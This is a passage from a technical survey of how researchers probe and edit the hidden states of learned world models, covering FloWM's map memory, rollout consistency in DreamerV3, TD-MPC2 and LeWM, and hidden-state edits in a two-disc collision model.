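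Removing v had no clear effect on next-step prediction error in any of the five models. In the model that Aadithiyan examined most closely, it also had no clear effect on how far latent rollouts drifted from reality. Aadithiyan accepts that v does not control short-term prediction accuracy, but still describes it as "causally load-bearing". The results support a narrower claim, that v carries information from step to step that an outside observer can read.

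That information may still help warn of unreliable rollouts. On CartPole, the trained probe's output was higher when latent rollouts drifted further from reality (correlation 0.39) and when they overestimated the reward (0.48). Aadithiyan tried to use the probe's output to correct the value estimates from these rollouts, but giving less weight to rollouts with high outputs made the estimates worse, and stopping such rollouts early did not reliably improve them.

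A better test of whether the model uses v would measure how widely the dynamics predictor spreads its probabilities after the edit. If the predictor uses v to estimate how uncertain the next observation is, lowering h · v in a state that follows many surprises should narrow this spread, while random edits of the same size should not. Average prediction error could stay the same, which would explain why the existing tests found no effect.

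## Two readings of one memory for objects out of view

A trained probe's score depends on the probe as well as on the hidden state it reads. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) trained two probes on the same world model's memory to locate moving blocks that had left the camera's view. One probe located 66% of them and the other located 89%.

### A memory laid out as a map

The world model is FloWM, which Lillemark, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Flow Equivariant World Models*. It predicts what an agent will see as it walks around a room where coloured blocks slide across the floor and bounce off the walls. Its hidden state consists of five maps of the floor from above, centred on the agent. One map is for blocks that stand still, and the other four are for blocks moving in each of the four directions along the floor's axes. Each map has 33 × 33 cells, and each cell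 holds 256 learned numbers, for a total of about 1.4 million numbers across the five maps.

FloWM updates the map with four operations:

1. *Move.* Each directional copy shifts by one cell in its own direction. All five copies also shift or rotate to offset the agent's own movement. A block sliding east should sit in the eastward copy, which carries it along even when it is out of view.
2. *Mix.* A small learned filter combines the five copies across neighbouring cells. When a block bounces, this step can pass its content to the copy for the opposite direction.
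3. *Render.* When there is no camera frame, a learned decoder draws the predicted frame from the cells in view.
4. *Write.* A learned network writes a frame into the 177 cells in front of the agent. It uses the camera frame if there is one and the rendered frame otherwise.

The built-in movement greatly reduces prediction error. Over 70 predicted frames, Lillemark and colleagues measured an error 27 times higher than the full FloWM's for a model based on DreamerV3's recurrent state, and about 13 times higher for FloWM without its velocity copies.

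### Seventy steps with frames, seventy without

In each test video, FloWM receives camera frames and the agent's actions for 70 steps, then only the actions for a 70-step latent rollout. The camera covers 60°, so about four-fifths of the test answers concern blocks out of view. At every step of the rollout, the trained probe predicts which cell each of six blocks occupies. A neighbouring cell counts as wrong, and random guessing would score below 0.1%.

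The blocks and the agent in these videos move at random, so the trajectories aren't scripted. But the researchers control when the observations stop, and the simulator gives the true positions throughout. Since the blocks keep moving, even a perfect record of the last camera frame would soon give the wrong positions.

### What separates 66% from 89%

The *single-cell probe* scores each cell separately, using a linear formula on the numbers that the five copies hold for that cell. It can find a block only if FloWM stores it in the right cell and in a form that a weighted sum can detect. The *whole-grid probe* is a convolutional network that receives all the cells at once. McMillen and Yilmaz rebuilt it from the description by Lillemark and colleagues. For each colour of block, it has more than half as many parameters as FloWM.

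| Trained probe | Parameters per colour | Blocks in view | Blocks out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cell | 1,282 | 95.7% | 66.1% |
| Whole-grid | 7.06 million | 96.5% | 88.6% |

About a quarter of the whole-grid probe's correct answers for out-of-view blocks therefore depend on neighbouring cells or on a nonlinear combination of numbers. The experiment doesn't show which, because the two probes differ in both reach and capacity.

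FloWM's mix step might leave a block's content one cell away from its true position, in which case a probe that covers a slightly wider area could still recover the position from the memory. Or the content might run past a wall, since the mix step applies the same weights everywhere, regardless of where the walls are. The large network might then compute the bounce itself, and its answer would be right even though the memory was wrong.

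Two more trained probes could separate these explanations. A linear probe on each 3 × 3 patch of cells would take in neighbouring cells with only about 11,500 weights, while a small nonlinear network restricted to one cell would add capacity without widening the input. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) made the first comparison on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its linear probes predicted how the agent would later move onto each square or push a box off it. Widening the input from one square to nine raised the number of parameters from 160 to 1,440 but hardly improved the score, so the agent's network stores this information at the square concerned.

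FloWM's memory may contain more than the higher figure indicates, because the rebuilt whole-grid probe scored 90% over all blocks, whereas Lillemark and colleagues reported 96% for theirs. The lower figure comes closer to measuring whether FloWM keeps each block in its proper cell, and the higher one whether the information survives in any form.

### When the trained probe does the work

Suppose a hidden state recorded only where a block was last seen, its direction and the number of steps since. A strong enough probe network could calculate the block's present cell from these, even if the world model had never updated the position. In the extreme case, where a representation preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it (Hewitt and Liang, 2019, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*).

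They proposed *control tasks* to measure how much a trained probe can learn by itself. In one, they assigned every English word an arbitrary label from the 45 used for parts of speech. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising the one given to each word. They trained probes on the internal states of the language model ELMo, once with the real parts of speech and once with the arbitrary labels.

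| Trained probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference *selectivity*. All three probes do equally well on the real labels, but the large network could have got much of its score by memorising words. Limiting it to 10 hidden units reduced the memorising and barely lowered its accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, a popular remedy that randomly switches off units during training, did not reduce the memorising.

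Control tasks suit words because the same words recur in the test data. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that it is less clear how to apply them to other properties. For trajectories, researchers often shuffle the targets instead. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences. On a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, its trained probes score almost 100% with the real labels and 50% with the shuffled ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, judge the errors of their trained probes against the error of a shuffled-target control. They also keep each episode entirely in either the training or the test data, so that a trained probe can't benefit from having seen the neighbouring steps. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies robot-control models, compares true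 and shuffled labels across trained probes of increasing width.

Shuffling can't show whether a trained probe calculates the answer from real information. It breaks the relation between the hidden state and the target, so even a probe that could calculate the block's cell from the real data will fail on shuffled data. A low control score on new episodes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

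An *input-only baseline*, a similar probe trained on the raw input, addresses this problem. If it does as well as the probe trained on the hidden state, the hidden state may have added nothing. Bush and colleagues gave their baseline the current Sokoban board, and it did far worse than the probes that read the agent's network.

But the baseline has to be strong. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (2026) examines Toto, a model of monitoring data from computer systems. On one label, a probe of Toto's internal states scored 0.766, while a linear probe given six summary statistics of the input scored 0.409. The best model trained on the raw data scored 0.633, which reduced Toto's apparent advantage from 0.36 to 0.13. For FloWM, a comparable baseline would be a network trained to predict each block's cell from the 70 frames and all 140 actions.

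There is some evidence that seven million parameters aren't enough by themselves for a probe to locate blocks. Lillemark and colleagues trained probes of about that size on two video-generating models, and the probes located blocks on less than 1% of steps. They read only one intermediate layer of each model, though, so the information may have been elsewhere. When McMillen and Yilmaz trained whole-grid probes on FloWM using videos with unfamiliar block velocities, the probes simply memorised, fitting 93% of the training answers but finding only 6% of blocks in new videos.

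Researchers disagree about which trained probe to prefer. Belinkov reports an argument for using the most complex probe available, because it best estimates how much information is present. Another proposal is to penalize a probe's accuracy for its complexity, and a third is to report the trade-off between accuracy and complexity across a range of probes. The third would suit FloWM best, since results from two probes of very different complexity give little indication of where the gain comes from.

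### Reading the map without fitting anything

Running a scripted trajectory avoids these problems because it doesn't require fitting a probe, which could memorise labels or compute the answer itself. But the investigator has to name the regions of the plot, and projecting 1.4 million numbers onto it might hide the memory of the block.

FloWM's layout allows a more direct test. An investigator could run the model on two videos that are identical except that one has no red block. Blocks pass through each other in this room, so removing one leaves the others' paths unchanged. Subtracting one memory from the other and plotting the size of the difference in each cell would show where the memory depends on the red block. The peak should follow the block's true position after it leaves the view and turn with it at each wall. A peak one cell off would support the displacement explanation, and a peak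 beyond the wall would suggest that the whole-grid probe had corrected a mistake. The plot wouldn't show whether the content identifies the block as red. It also wouldn't show whether FloWM's later predictions use that content, which would take an intervention to test.

Scripts could also help explain a result that is still unexplained. Some blocks appear in only one of the 70 camera frames, and a single frame should show a block's position but not its direction. Yet more than 100 steps later, the whole-grid probe still locates 30% of those that are out of view. In a related check, when the probe's answer was one of the four cells the block could have reached, it was the cell in the true direction 89% of the time.

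McMillen and Yilmaz have not identified the cue. It could be a sliver of the block in a neighbouring frame. They count a sighting only when at least 12 pixels are visible, so a smaller sliver wouldn't count but could still reveal the block's direction. The block's absence from a neighbouring frame is also informative, because a block that has just appeared must have come from outside the view. A script could erase the slivers and leave everything else unchanged. If the model then chose the correct direction only one time in four, the slivers were the cue.

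### Why blocks in view are a poor test

During the second half of a video, FloWM receives no frames, and "in view" means that a block lies where the camera would be pointing. The model therefore gets no more information about a block in view than about one behind the agent. The whole-grid probe still scores 8 points higher on blocks in view, and 7.5 points higher when McMillen and Yilmaz compare blocks last seen equally long ago. When a block enters the view, the score rises from 89.6% to 94.2%.

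They attribute this to the *write-back*, in which FloWM writes its own rendered frame into the cells in view. The frame comes from the memory, so it can't add information about where the block is, but it may make the existing information easier to read. The single-cell probe's much larger gap, 96% in view against 66% out of view, fits this explanation.

McMillen and Yilmaz tried to isolate the effect by reading the memory just before each write. But they had trained the whole-grid probe on memories from after the write, and it was less accurate on memories from before the write, even for blocks that stayed in view (84% against 97%). So they compare memories only on blocks out of view. On these, FloWM's memory fades slowly: the whole-grid probe finds 96% of blocks two to four steps after they were last seen, about 90% after 10 to 99 steps, and 82% at the longest gaps.

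Tests that score only a model's output video need no trained probe, but they also mix memory with rendering. If an object is missing, the model may have forgotten it or failed to draw it. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) asked video models to show a process such as water filling a glass, turn the camera away or hide the scene, and then reveal it again. None of the nine models tested succeeded on even 10% of the 225 tasks. Averaged over Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process advanced in 85% of videos when it stayed visible and in 17% when it was hidden. *World Observer* (2026) still reports objects that are lost, frozen or replaced by different objects when they should return to view.

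Probing the hidden state during a rollout can distinguish the two readings. *STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) did this with DreamerV3 and the paper's own variant of it, in a simple world where each action changes an object's colour, or its size and shape. After 15 random actions without frames, a trained probe could no longer read the shape reliably from DreamerV3's state but read it almost perfectly from the variant's. The probe didn't receive the actions, so it could not have computed the new shape if the state had stored only the old one.

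### Motion outside the built-in velocities

In all the videos so far, blocks moved one cell per step along one axis, which is the motion FloWM's five copies are designed for. McMillen and Yilmaz also generated 1,024 videos in which blocks could move diagonally or two cells per step. The table shows the share of out-of-view blocks found in these videos. The FloWM results use whole-grid probes.

| Memory | One cell along an axis | Diagonal | Two cells on at least one axis |
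|---|---|---|---|
| FloWM, released | 72.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| FloWM, fine-tuned on the new videos | 39.1% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Tracker allowing speeds 0 and 1 | 89.9% | 93.1% | 4.9% |
| Tracker allowing speeds 0, 1 and 2 | 91.0% | 94.1% | 93.9% |

As with the Key model's long wait, ordinary test data could not have exposed this failure, because they contained no such motion. Part of the released model's drop may come from the probe, which was not trained on memories of such videos. But the error in FloWM's predicted frames, which is measured without a probe, was also 23 times higher than on the standard videos.

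The mix step can move content by one cell, so in principle it could combine with a copy's own shift to carry a block diagonally. Fine-tuning for 20,000 steps did not reliably teach FloWM to do this. A model trained from scratch on the new videos found only 8% of diagonal blocks, but it also handled familiar motion poorly, and McMillen and Yilmaz ran each training only once. The results therefore don't rule out that FloWM could learn diagonal motion.

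The tracker in the table stores each block's position and velocity as plain numbers, so it needs no trained probe. The comparison favors the tracker, because the simulator gives it the blocks' outlines, their positions with slight noise, the walls and the identity of each block it detects. On the standard videos it finds 91% of out-of-view blocks. That is 2 points more than FloWM when the whole-grid probe reads FloWM's memory and 25 points more when the single-cell probe does, so FloWM's apparent deficit depends largely on the choice of probe.

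The tracker also depends on assumptions about motion. When limited to speeds of 0 and 1, it finds 5% of the fastest blocks, compared with about 60% with no assumption about speed. Allowing a speed of 2 fixes this with little downside. FloWM would need 25 copies of its map to cover the same velocities with built-in shifts, and McMillen and Yilmaz did not train such a model. They tested one released model in one synthetic room, so the gap between the two probes may be much larger or smaller for a memory that isn't laid out as a map.

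## Predicted and observed hidden states in three control tasks

A trained probe reads a hidden state at a single moment, so it may recover a pole's angle almost perfectly even if the model predicts that the pole will move the wrong way at the next step. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested how well world models predict such changes by comparing the hidden states the models predict from actions alone with those they infer when they also receive the observations.

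### Two conditions for a faithful model

In the environments they used, the true state s changes by a fixed rule, s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)), where a(t) is the action. A world model's encoder infers a hidden state z(t) from the observations and actions so far, and its dynamics network M predicts the next hidden state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call the model *faithful* if it meets two conditions once it has received enough observations to work out the state:

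- *Dynamics equivariance*: M(z(t), a(t)) = z(t+1). Taking a real step and then encoding the result gives the same hidden state as encoding first and then predicting the step.
- *State sufficiency*: if z(t) = z′(t′) for two moments in any two trajectories, then s(t) = s′(t′). Different true states never share a hidden state.

The second condition is necessary because a model could meet the first by encoding every situation as the same vector, which is easy to predict. LeWM, introduced in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), learns an encoder and a predictor from video and actions, without rewards, and its loss includes a term that keeps the encoded frames spread out to prevent this. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that without that term, the prediction error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, while the success rate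 at pushing a block into place fell from 92% to 2%.

State sufficiency is a stricter condition than most single tasks require. A reward model for the Key task can discard everything about the past except whether the agent has the key. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider require the model to represent the whole state because they want one that would still work if the task changed.

### Latent rollout consistency

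*Latent rollout consistency* (LRC) measures how closely a model meets the first condition over many steps. The model encodes the first observation of a recorded episode, then runs a latent rollout of H steps using the recorded actions. Separately, it infers the hidden state at step H from the real observations. LRC is the R² between the predicted and inferred hidden states across all episodes. It is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if the model always predicts the average.

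Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and there are four episodes.

| Episode | First number, inferred | First number, predicted | Second number, inferred | Second number, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The inferred values of the first number have a mean of 3, and their squared distances from it add up to 20. The squared prediction errors add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. For the second number both sums are 4, so R² is 0. LRC weights each number by how much it varies, which gives

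LRC = 1 − (2 + 4)/(20 + 4) = 0.75

A plain average would be 0.45. Like a PCA plot, the weighted score can miss an important quantity that barely moves the hidden state.

To check the score, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also used trained probes to decode the predicted hidden states into physical quantities, then computed R² against the simulator with each quantity weighted equally. The two scores ranked the models similarly (correlation 0.81), although the physical version was more favorable to models trained on pixels.

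### Three models, with and without a camera

DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM were trained on Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher, the same three tasks as in Aadithiyan's study. TD-MPC2 learns to predict its next hidden state, the reward and the value of a situation, but doesn't reconstruct the observation. TD-MPC2 and LeWM, unlike DreamerV3, don't carry a memory between observations. When the observations are pixels, they encode the latest three frames, and this encoding serves as a hidden state only once a rollout begins.

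Each of the three models was trained on each task four times from the simulator's true state and four times from rendered images, giving 72 trained models. The test set for each task had 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, with random actions that included bursts of strong pushes to reach a wide range of states. The rewards for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 came from running their learned controllers. LeWM has no controller, so a planner searched for action sequences whose predicted states came close to the goal.

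### High reward with poor rollouts

On CartPole, all three models' rollouts from pixels departed from the real trajectory within 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could still earn high rewards when their rollouts were poor.

TD-MPC2's controller doesn't need long rollouts because it looks only three steps ahead and relies on a learned value estimate for everything after that. To find out how much this estimate contributed, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with the frozen dynamics alone. Once the planner looked 20 to 50 steps ahead, the models trained on true states still scored about 900 on the two swing-up tasks, roughly as much as with their own controller. The models trained on pixels levelled off at about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, where looking one step ahead is enough,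 both kinds of model did well.

The dynamics may not account for all of that drop. The planner scored each predicted state by decoding it with a trained probe, and such decoders can be less accurate on predicted states than on encoded ones. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) measured this for a small network that estimates the number of steps to a goal. With the released LeWM weights, the network's error was 74% higher on predicted states.

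Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then examined a single released TD-MPC2 model with 317 million parameters, trained on 30 tasks from true states. Across the tasks, reward and 30-step LRC were uncorrelated (ρ = −0.11, p = 0.56). On most of the tasks with a two-legged walker, the model earned near-maximal reward with an LRC close to zero. But some tasks are easier to control or harder to predict than others, so better rollouts could still raise the reward on any one task. LRC was lower on tasks whose true state had more variables (ρ = −0.53).

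The low scores did not depend on the random test actions either. On trajectories from each model's own controller, LRC was equal to or lower than it was with random actions in every case except LeWM from pixels on Reacher.

Knowledge of the dynamics might also be stored outside the dynamics network. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) took agents that had learned only the value of each action for several goals, and searched for a transition rule that made those values consistent. The recovered rules were accurate, and their accuracy correlated strongly with the agents' performance (ρ = 0.98). TD-MPC2's value estimates could contain similar information, but values for several goals provide more information about the dynamics. In a maze with one goal, the optimal values show only how far each square is from the goal, so squares at the same distance have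 the same value.

Low reward also doesn't reliably show that a model has learned the dynamics poorly. In Singh's experiments, a LeWM model reached only 26% of goals that were 100 steps away in a simple two-room world. When Singh replaced the formula that the planner used to score predicted states, without changing the model, the success rate rose to 98%. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) had already found, in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, that the accuracy of one-step predictions doesn't always correlate with control performance.

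### Missing velocities

The trained probes suggest that one reason pixel models predict badly is that they encode velocity less accurately. Relative to a shuffled-target control, errors in decoded positions were mostly between 0 and 7%, with little difference between pixel and true-state models. Errors in decoded velocities were between 3 and 22%, and were consistently higher for pixel models. A single image doesn't show velocity, so the encoder has to infer it from several.

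Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested the explanation on CartPole by training new pixel models that also received the true velocities. The models received these velocities only while encoding observations and had to update them on their own during the rollout.

| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
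| DreamerV3 | Images and velocity | 37.9% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | Three frames | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | Three frames and velocity | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWM | Three frames | 96.7% | 10.2% |
| LeWM | Three frames and velocity | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| LeWM | One frame | 79.4% | 130.4% |

Adding velocity as an input closed most of the gap between TD-MPC2's predicted and observed hidden states at ten steps. It didn't help DreamerV3, possibly because the velocity was given to the network that revises the hidden state after an observation and not to the one that predicts it beforehand.

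The last row shows why LRC is not enough without the second condition. With a single frame, LeWM's hidden state contains no usable velocity, but its ten-step LRC is still 79.4%. The test episodes start almost at rest, so ten steps may be too few for the missing velocity to matter much.

Better rollouts didn't reliably bring more reward, either. A TD-MPC2 model given one frame and the true velocity earned 865, almost as much as the 878 earned with true states, although its 30-step LRC was 5.0%, compared with 83.4% with true states. The matching LeWM model had an LRC of 94.4% but earned 195. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging the pole up takes much longer than 30 steps, so a high 30-step LRC doesn't guarantee a usable plan.

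They also claim that none of the models they studied solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. This is too strong for LeWM trained on true states, which had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps on CartPole and earned 757 with a planner that relied entirely on its predictions.

Missing information can't be the only problem. In another experiment, LeWM received the true CartPole state after fixed, exactly reversible layers had scrambled its numbers, so the input still contained everything needed to predict the next state. The planner solved the task with one layer but failed with two or three, and LRC fell in those cases too.

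### Perfect decoding with wrong dynamics

To separate decoding from prediction completely, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built a CartPole example with no learned world model. A planner used the real simulator to predict the results of its actions, and the researchers added noise in different places.

In the first version, the hidden state was the true state, and the noise affected only the predicted transitions. The trained probes kept an R² of 1 at every noise level because they read the current state, which was always correct. The planner chose actions using the noisy predictions, and its reward fell along with LRC. Scrambling the state beforehand made a linear probe fail even without noise, while a nonlinear probe stayed at 1, so neither probe's score reflected the quality of the predictions.

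The third version kept the transitions exact and put the noise in the encoder. Decoding stayed accurate and the reward could stay high, but LRC collapsed because small errors in the starting state grew during the rollout. A low LRC therefore isn't enough to tell whether the encoder or the dynamics network is at fault. A good dynamics network will score badly if it starts from a slightly wrong state, and the fault may barely affect a planner that encodes a new observation at every step.

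### What an average leaves out

LRC gives a single number over 1,000 trajectories, which makes training runs easy to compare. Unlike the 2022 plots, it doesn't require named task events, a two-dimensional map or judgement by eye.

But R², like the Key model's average error, can look good even when the model fails on a rare trajectory. Suppose a world model for the Key task records whether the agent has the key as 0 or 1, and the agent has it in half of 1,000 test episodes. The squared distances from the mean add up to 1,000 × 0.25 = 250. If the model predicts this number correctly in 999 episodes and gets it completely wrong in the one episode with a long wait at the treasure, R² is 1 − 1/250 = 0.996.

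LRC might not fall at all in this case, because its target is the hidden state that the model itself infers from the observations. If the memory drifts from "no key" to "key" during the wait and the latent rollout drifts the same way, the two states agree and the score is perfect. Catching the error requires the true task state, either on a plot or through a trained probe applied to that episode.

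Averages can also mix kinds of error that matter differently. Min and colleagues restarted a simulator from the same state with different actions, and split the prediction error into a part shared by all the actions and a part that differs between them. After one change to LeWM's training, the total error on the block-pushing task fell but the second part grew, so the model became worse at predicting how the choice of action affects the outcome. This happened in only one of 40 comparisons. In a separate test of four other models on four tasks, the shared part was larger in 14 of 16 cases. In six of those 14, correcting the smaller part still improved the ranking of candidate actions more than correcting the shared part did.

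The choice of baseline matters too, since a model could predict well by recalling similar trajectories from its training. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, compared TD-MPC2 on Pendulum with simple baselines, including one that looks up the nearest recorded observation and continues from there. They trained five models in each of seven settings. The models clearly beat the best baseline in two settings after 5 steps, in six after 10 and in none after 25.

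The comparison behind LRC would also work on scripted trajectories. An investigator could run a trajectory twice, once with observations and once as a latent rollout, and plot the distance between the two hidden states, marking the task events. R² needs many episodes, so the investigator could instead scale the distance by its typical size on ordinary trajectories. A jump at the pick-up would show that the model can't predict the event's effect, even if it registers the event correctly after receiving the observation.

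### What a model assumes about a new task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) avoids reading the hidden state. Its *inductive bias probe* tests how a model generalises when it learns a new quantity from very little data, so it is not a trained probe in the usual sense. If the network has organised its knowledge around the true state, and the new quantity depends only on that state, a few examples should lead it to treat inputs with the same state alike.

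In their simplest test, an agent moves along a line of five positions, and a network learns to predict the next move from the moves so far. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and computed two scores on new sequences:

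- *Respecting state*: how often two sequences that end in the same state get the same prediction.
- *Distinguishing state*: how often two sequences that end in different states get different predictions.

A network that always answers 1 does perfectly on the first score but fails on the second, so both are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They ran the same test on the board game Othello, where the state is the whole board.

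| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| LSTM, no earlier training | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Before fine-tuning, every trained network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time in both settings. The LSTM had learned something about positions on the line, but on Othello the transformer did no better than a copy that had never learned the game. This is partly because the networks tended to treat different boards alike when the boards allowed the same next moves, and predicting a legal move doesn't require telling such boards apart.

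In the main experiment, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planetary orbits from ten million simulated sequences, and its R² on new orbits exceeded 0.9999. After fine-tuning on small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of gravity and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. With answers from a simple method that received the true state, the search found the correct law every time.

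The scores depend on the amount of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the Othello transformer on 10 examples instead of 100 raises its score for respecting state from 0.70 to 0.86 and lowers its score for distinguishing state from 0.62 to 0.36. The scores are therefore better for comparing networks under the same procedure than for deciding whether a network has "learned" a world. Like a scripted trajectory, the test requires the investigator to specify the true state in advance. It also examines fine-tuned copies, whose weights differ from those of the original network.

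*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the planetary failure to design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and learned a separate code for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on plain coordinates with some noise added. When a transformer received only the last two positions, a linear probe recovered the gravitational force from its internal state with an R² of about 0.999. When a transformer received 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the dimensions of the elliptical orbit. The transformer with the longer history predicted orbits better, so training for accurate prediction alone would favour encoding the ellipse over the force.

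These results show what a trained probe can read from each transformer, but not how the transformer would generalise to a new task. In the simulations, the force depends only on the planet's position, which is part of the input, so a probe could easily decode the force from the short-history model even if the model doesn't use it for prediction. Fine-tuning both transformers on small datasets, as Vafa and colleagues did, would show whether the one from which the force is easier to decode also generalises according to Newton's law.

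## Editing the hidden state of a collision model and a Sokoban agent

A hidden state can change correctly at every task event without affecting the output. Suppose a reward model has two numbers that both go from 0 to 1 when the agent picks up the key, but only the second affects the output. The two numbers agree on every trajectory, so no script or trained probe could show which one matters. Setting the first number to 0 by hand would leave the reward unchanged, showing that the output doesn't depend on it.

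Li and colleagues propose criteria for saying that a network contains a world model, by which they mean a representation of the state of the world, whether or not the network can simulate actions. A simple function, usually a linear one, must recover the world state from the network's internal state. They then define three further conditions:

- *Learned*: no equally simple function recovers the world state from the network's input.
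- *Emergent*: no simple function recovers it from the network's output. Otherwise the task itself forces the network to represent it.
- *Causal*: the represented state determines the output, or at least some aspect of it.

Their example of the causal condition is a network that predicts Amazon reviews one character at a time. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. The neuron influences the sentiment of the text but doesn't determine the next character.

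On ordinary inputs, a representation can seem to determine the output only because it matches whatever actually determines it, as with the two copies of the key. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing the causal condition on internal states that ordinary inputs don't produce. An intervention can create such states, but a network may behave strangely in a state it never normally reaches.

### Two runs that differ in one velocity

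*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) edits the hidden state of a world model of two discs that slide around a square arena and bounce off each other and the walls. The true state consists of eight numbers, two for each disc's position and two for its velocity, while the model's hidden state has 192. The model receives slightly noisy positions and velocities for the first five steps, then nothing until a final observation at step 7.

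The experiment starts with pairs of runs that have the same history and noise, except that at step 7 one component of one disc's velocity differs by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264. Liu and Chen subtract one run's hidden state from the other's. This cancels out most of what the runs share, such as the positions of the discs, which might hide the effect of the velocity in a PCA plot.

For each trained model, Liu and Chen collected 1,024 of these differences and found the four directions, u₁ to u₄, that captured the most of them. They then fitted a linear formula that calculates how far to move along each direction, given the true state and the desired change in velocity. The edit is

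h′ = h + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + c₃u₃ + c₄u₄

where the amounts c₁ to c₄ come from the formula. When they test an edit, the formula doesn't receive the hidden state that the model would have had after really observing the new velocity.

After this single edit, the model runs for 12 steps without observations. Liu and Chen compare its predictions with those of a simulator that starts from the changed velocity. Over the 12 steps, the largest velocity change moves a disc about 0.79 from where it would otherwise have been, roughly one and a half times its diameter.

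Edits along one or two directions failed, and four was the smallest number that passed, though Liu and Chen did not test three. They warn that this doesn't make the model's state four-dimensional. Four is also a number one might expect, because the experiment can change four velocity components and edits along two directions can't vary them all independently.

### What counted as a successful edit

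Liu and Chen scored each run on five errors, most of them scaled by the typical spread of the quantity concerned:

- the error in the edited velocity immediately after the edit
- the average error in 13 derived quantities at that moment, such as the distance between the discs
- the average error in all positions and velocities over the next 12 steps
- the largest error in the seven numbers that the edit should have left alone
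- the worst violation of physics, such as overlapping discs

A run passes if all five errors are below fixed thresholds. A model passes if at least 80% of its runs pass, the median errors are below the thresholds, and the control edits behave as expected. It must pass separately on runs where both discs move in straight lines throughout and on runs where the unedited trajectory includes a bounce.

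This test is stronger than the disputed DreamerV3 edit because it scores results against a simulator, while the DreamerV3 edit was judged mainly by the trained probe that had defined it. But the thresholds are loose. In straight-line runs, the edited velocity can be off by about 0.15 (0.389 times a typical spread of about 0.4) and still pass. Two of the three edit sizes are smaller than that. A model that did not respond to a change of 0.132 but was otherwise perfect would have a scaled error of at most about 0.2 over the next 12 steps, below the threshold of 0.287, and would pass the other measures too. If the three sizes are equally common, up to two-thirds of the straight-line runs could pass with the hidden state unedited.

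### Results on newly trained models

Liu and Chen developed the method on three models, settled all its settings, and then trained three more models from scratch. Each new model needed its own four directions and formula, so the experiment tests whether the procedure works on new models, not whether the same directions reappear.

| New model | Straight-line runs passed | Runs with a bounce passed |
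|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The third model failed on straight-line runs, but Liu and Chen had decided in advance that two passes out of three would be enough. Its 71.1% pass rate is close to what might be achieved with no edit. When the models received the changed velocity as an observation instead of an edit, at least 92.2% of runs passed in every test. Reporting the pass rate for the largest edits alone would show more clearly how much the edits contribute.

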